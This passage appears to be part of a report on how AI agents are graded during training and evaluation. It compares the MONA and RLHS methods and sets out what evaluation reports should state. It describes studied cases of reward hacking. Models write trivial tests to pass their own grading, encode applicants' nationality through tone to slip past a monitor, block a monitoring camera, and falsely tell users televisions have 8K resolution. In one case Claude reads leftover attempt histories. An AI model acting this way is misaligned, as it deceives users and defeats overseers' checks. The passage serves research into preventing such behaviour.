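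Freezing the criteria doesn't fully prevent this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can learn to meet a criterion's wording while violating its intent, so the unchanged criterion comes to measure something else. The survey proposes tracking this change with 1 minus the correlation between a criterion's current scores and its original ones, but nobody has yet validated the measure.

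Another option is to update the criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that derives new criteria by comparing pairs of outputs. The new criteria often covered evidence, practicality and attempts to game the grader, such as listing too many items. A developer who updates criteria this way still needs a separate, frozen set to tell whether the model has improved, because training scores from the start and the end measure different things.

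The timing of the grade also matters. An overseer can approve a step based on how useful it looks, or wait to see its results. In January 2025, one research group proposed the first approach and another proposed the second.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for approval before the consequences are known. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step for the sum of its present and future rewards:

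ordinary value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

A model can therefore learn to take an early step whose only benefit is that it makes a later grade easier to win. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help:

MONA value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps the overseer expects to be useful. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that would benefit it later.

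Google DeepMind researchers tested this by training a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to write test cases and then a program that passes them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then passed them with poor programs. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

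In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model given ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an otherwise identical application from an English teacher, it warned that the margin was extremely low. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

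In a third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world had to push one block into a hole while a camera monitored it. With a longer planning horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in a second block for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for rating a chatbot's advice after seeing its consequences. People who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation have to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards it for making people too optimistic. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a second model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out before the advice is rated.

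The main experiments use a shopping assistant. The user might need a television with 8K resolution but can't see which ones have it, so they have to ask. A purchase that doesn't meet the need scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option. Training the assistant on immediate ratings from a simulated user raised its ratings, but the true value to the user fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

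The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned whether the product met their needs. The participants shopped for assigned needs and made no real purchases, and the assistants' answers were written in advance. Even so, the result is good evidence that bad advice can get good ratings when people rate it immediately.

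The proposals mostly address different problems. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as making a false claim about a television that earns a high rating. In their test-writing task, a MONA model could still write a program that stores the expected answers. MONA may also stop a model from learning good strategies that people don't foresee, and its designers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

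The main risk in grading by outcomes is that the model may learn to influence them. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to mislead, as long as its words can't affect the simulated facts. This condition holds when the simulator looks up a television's resolution in a table, but it is harder to guarantee in longer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of a model made the loan decision, and approval was based on a score of the result. The cheating returned because the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed the applicant's nationality to that copy.

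Neither group ran the other's method on its own tasks, so there is no direct comparison. A reasonable rule is to reward outcomes when the agent can't influence how they are measured, and to use advance approval when it can. For example, a trusted rainfall record is a good basis for a reward. But if the grader relies on the agent's own note that it checked its sources, training on the outcome may teach the agent to write reassuring notes. An overseer who judges each step as the agent takes it avoids that problem, but may miss errors that only later steps expose.

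### What an evaluation report should state

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the graders saw. Hasanbeig and colleagues found that their judge passed 43% to 52% of one model's wrong spreadsheets when the files contained formulas without their calculated values. When the values were visible, it passed 30% to 35%, although the criteria and the agent's work were the same. An evaluation report should describe the files and logs that graders received, and whether they knew the outcome or had a reference answer. It should also identify the judge model, its instructions, the version of the criteria, and the runs that the developers used for revision.

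The percentage of outputs on which graders agree can be misleading because it includes agreement by chance. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 of 100 outputs, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but because each passes 90% of the outputs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, is therefore 0.44.

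The report should give the agreement from before the graders discussed their answers, and say how many runs more than one person graded.

Disputed runs and harness faults can change the score, so readers need the counts. For example, an agent's 100 attempts might include 60 passes, 30 failures, 6 runs still in dispute and 4 crashes caused by the harness.

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Exclude the crashes and count disputed runs as failures | 60/96, or 62.5% |
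| Exclude the crashes and count disputed runs as passes | 66/96, or 68.8% |
| Count crashes and disputed runs as failures | 60/100, or 60.0% |

The main score should follow the grading rule that the developers chose in advance, with scores under other rules reported beside it. The same applies to rules for scoring cheating, as in METR's three estimates.

Harness faults can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts, which the harness had not cleared. Developers who look for faults only in failed runs will inflate the score, so they should check successful runs the same way and list each exclusion with its reason.

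OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information.
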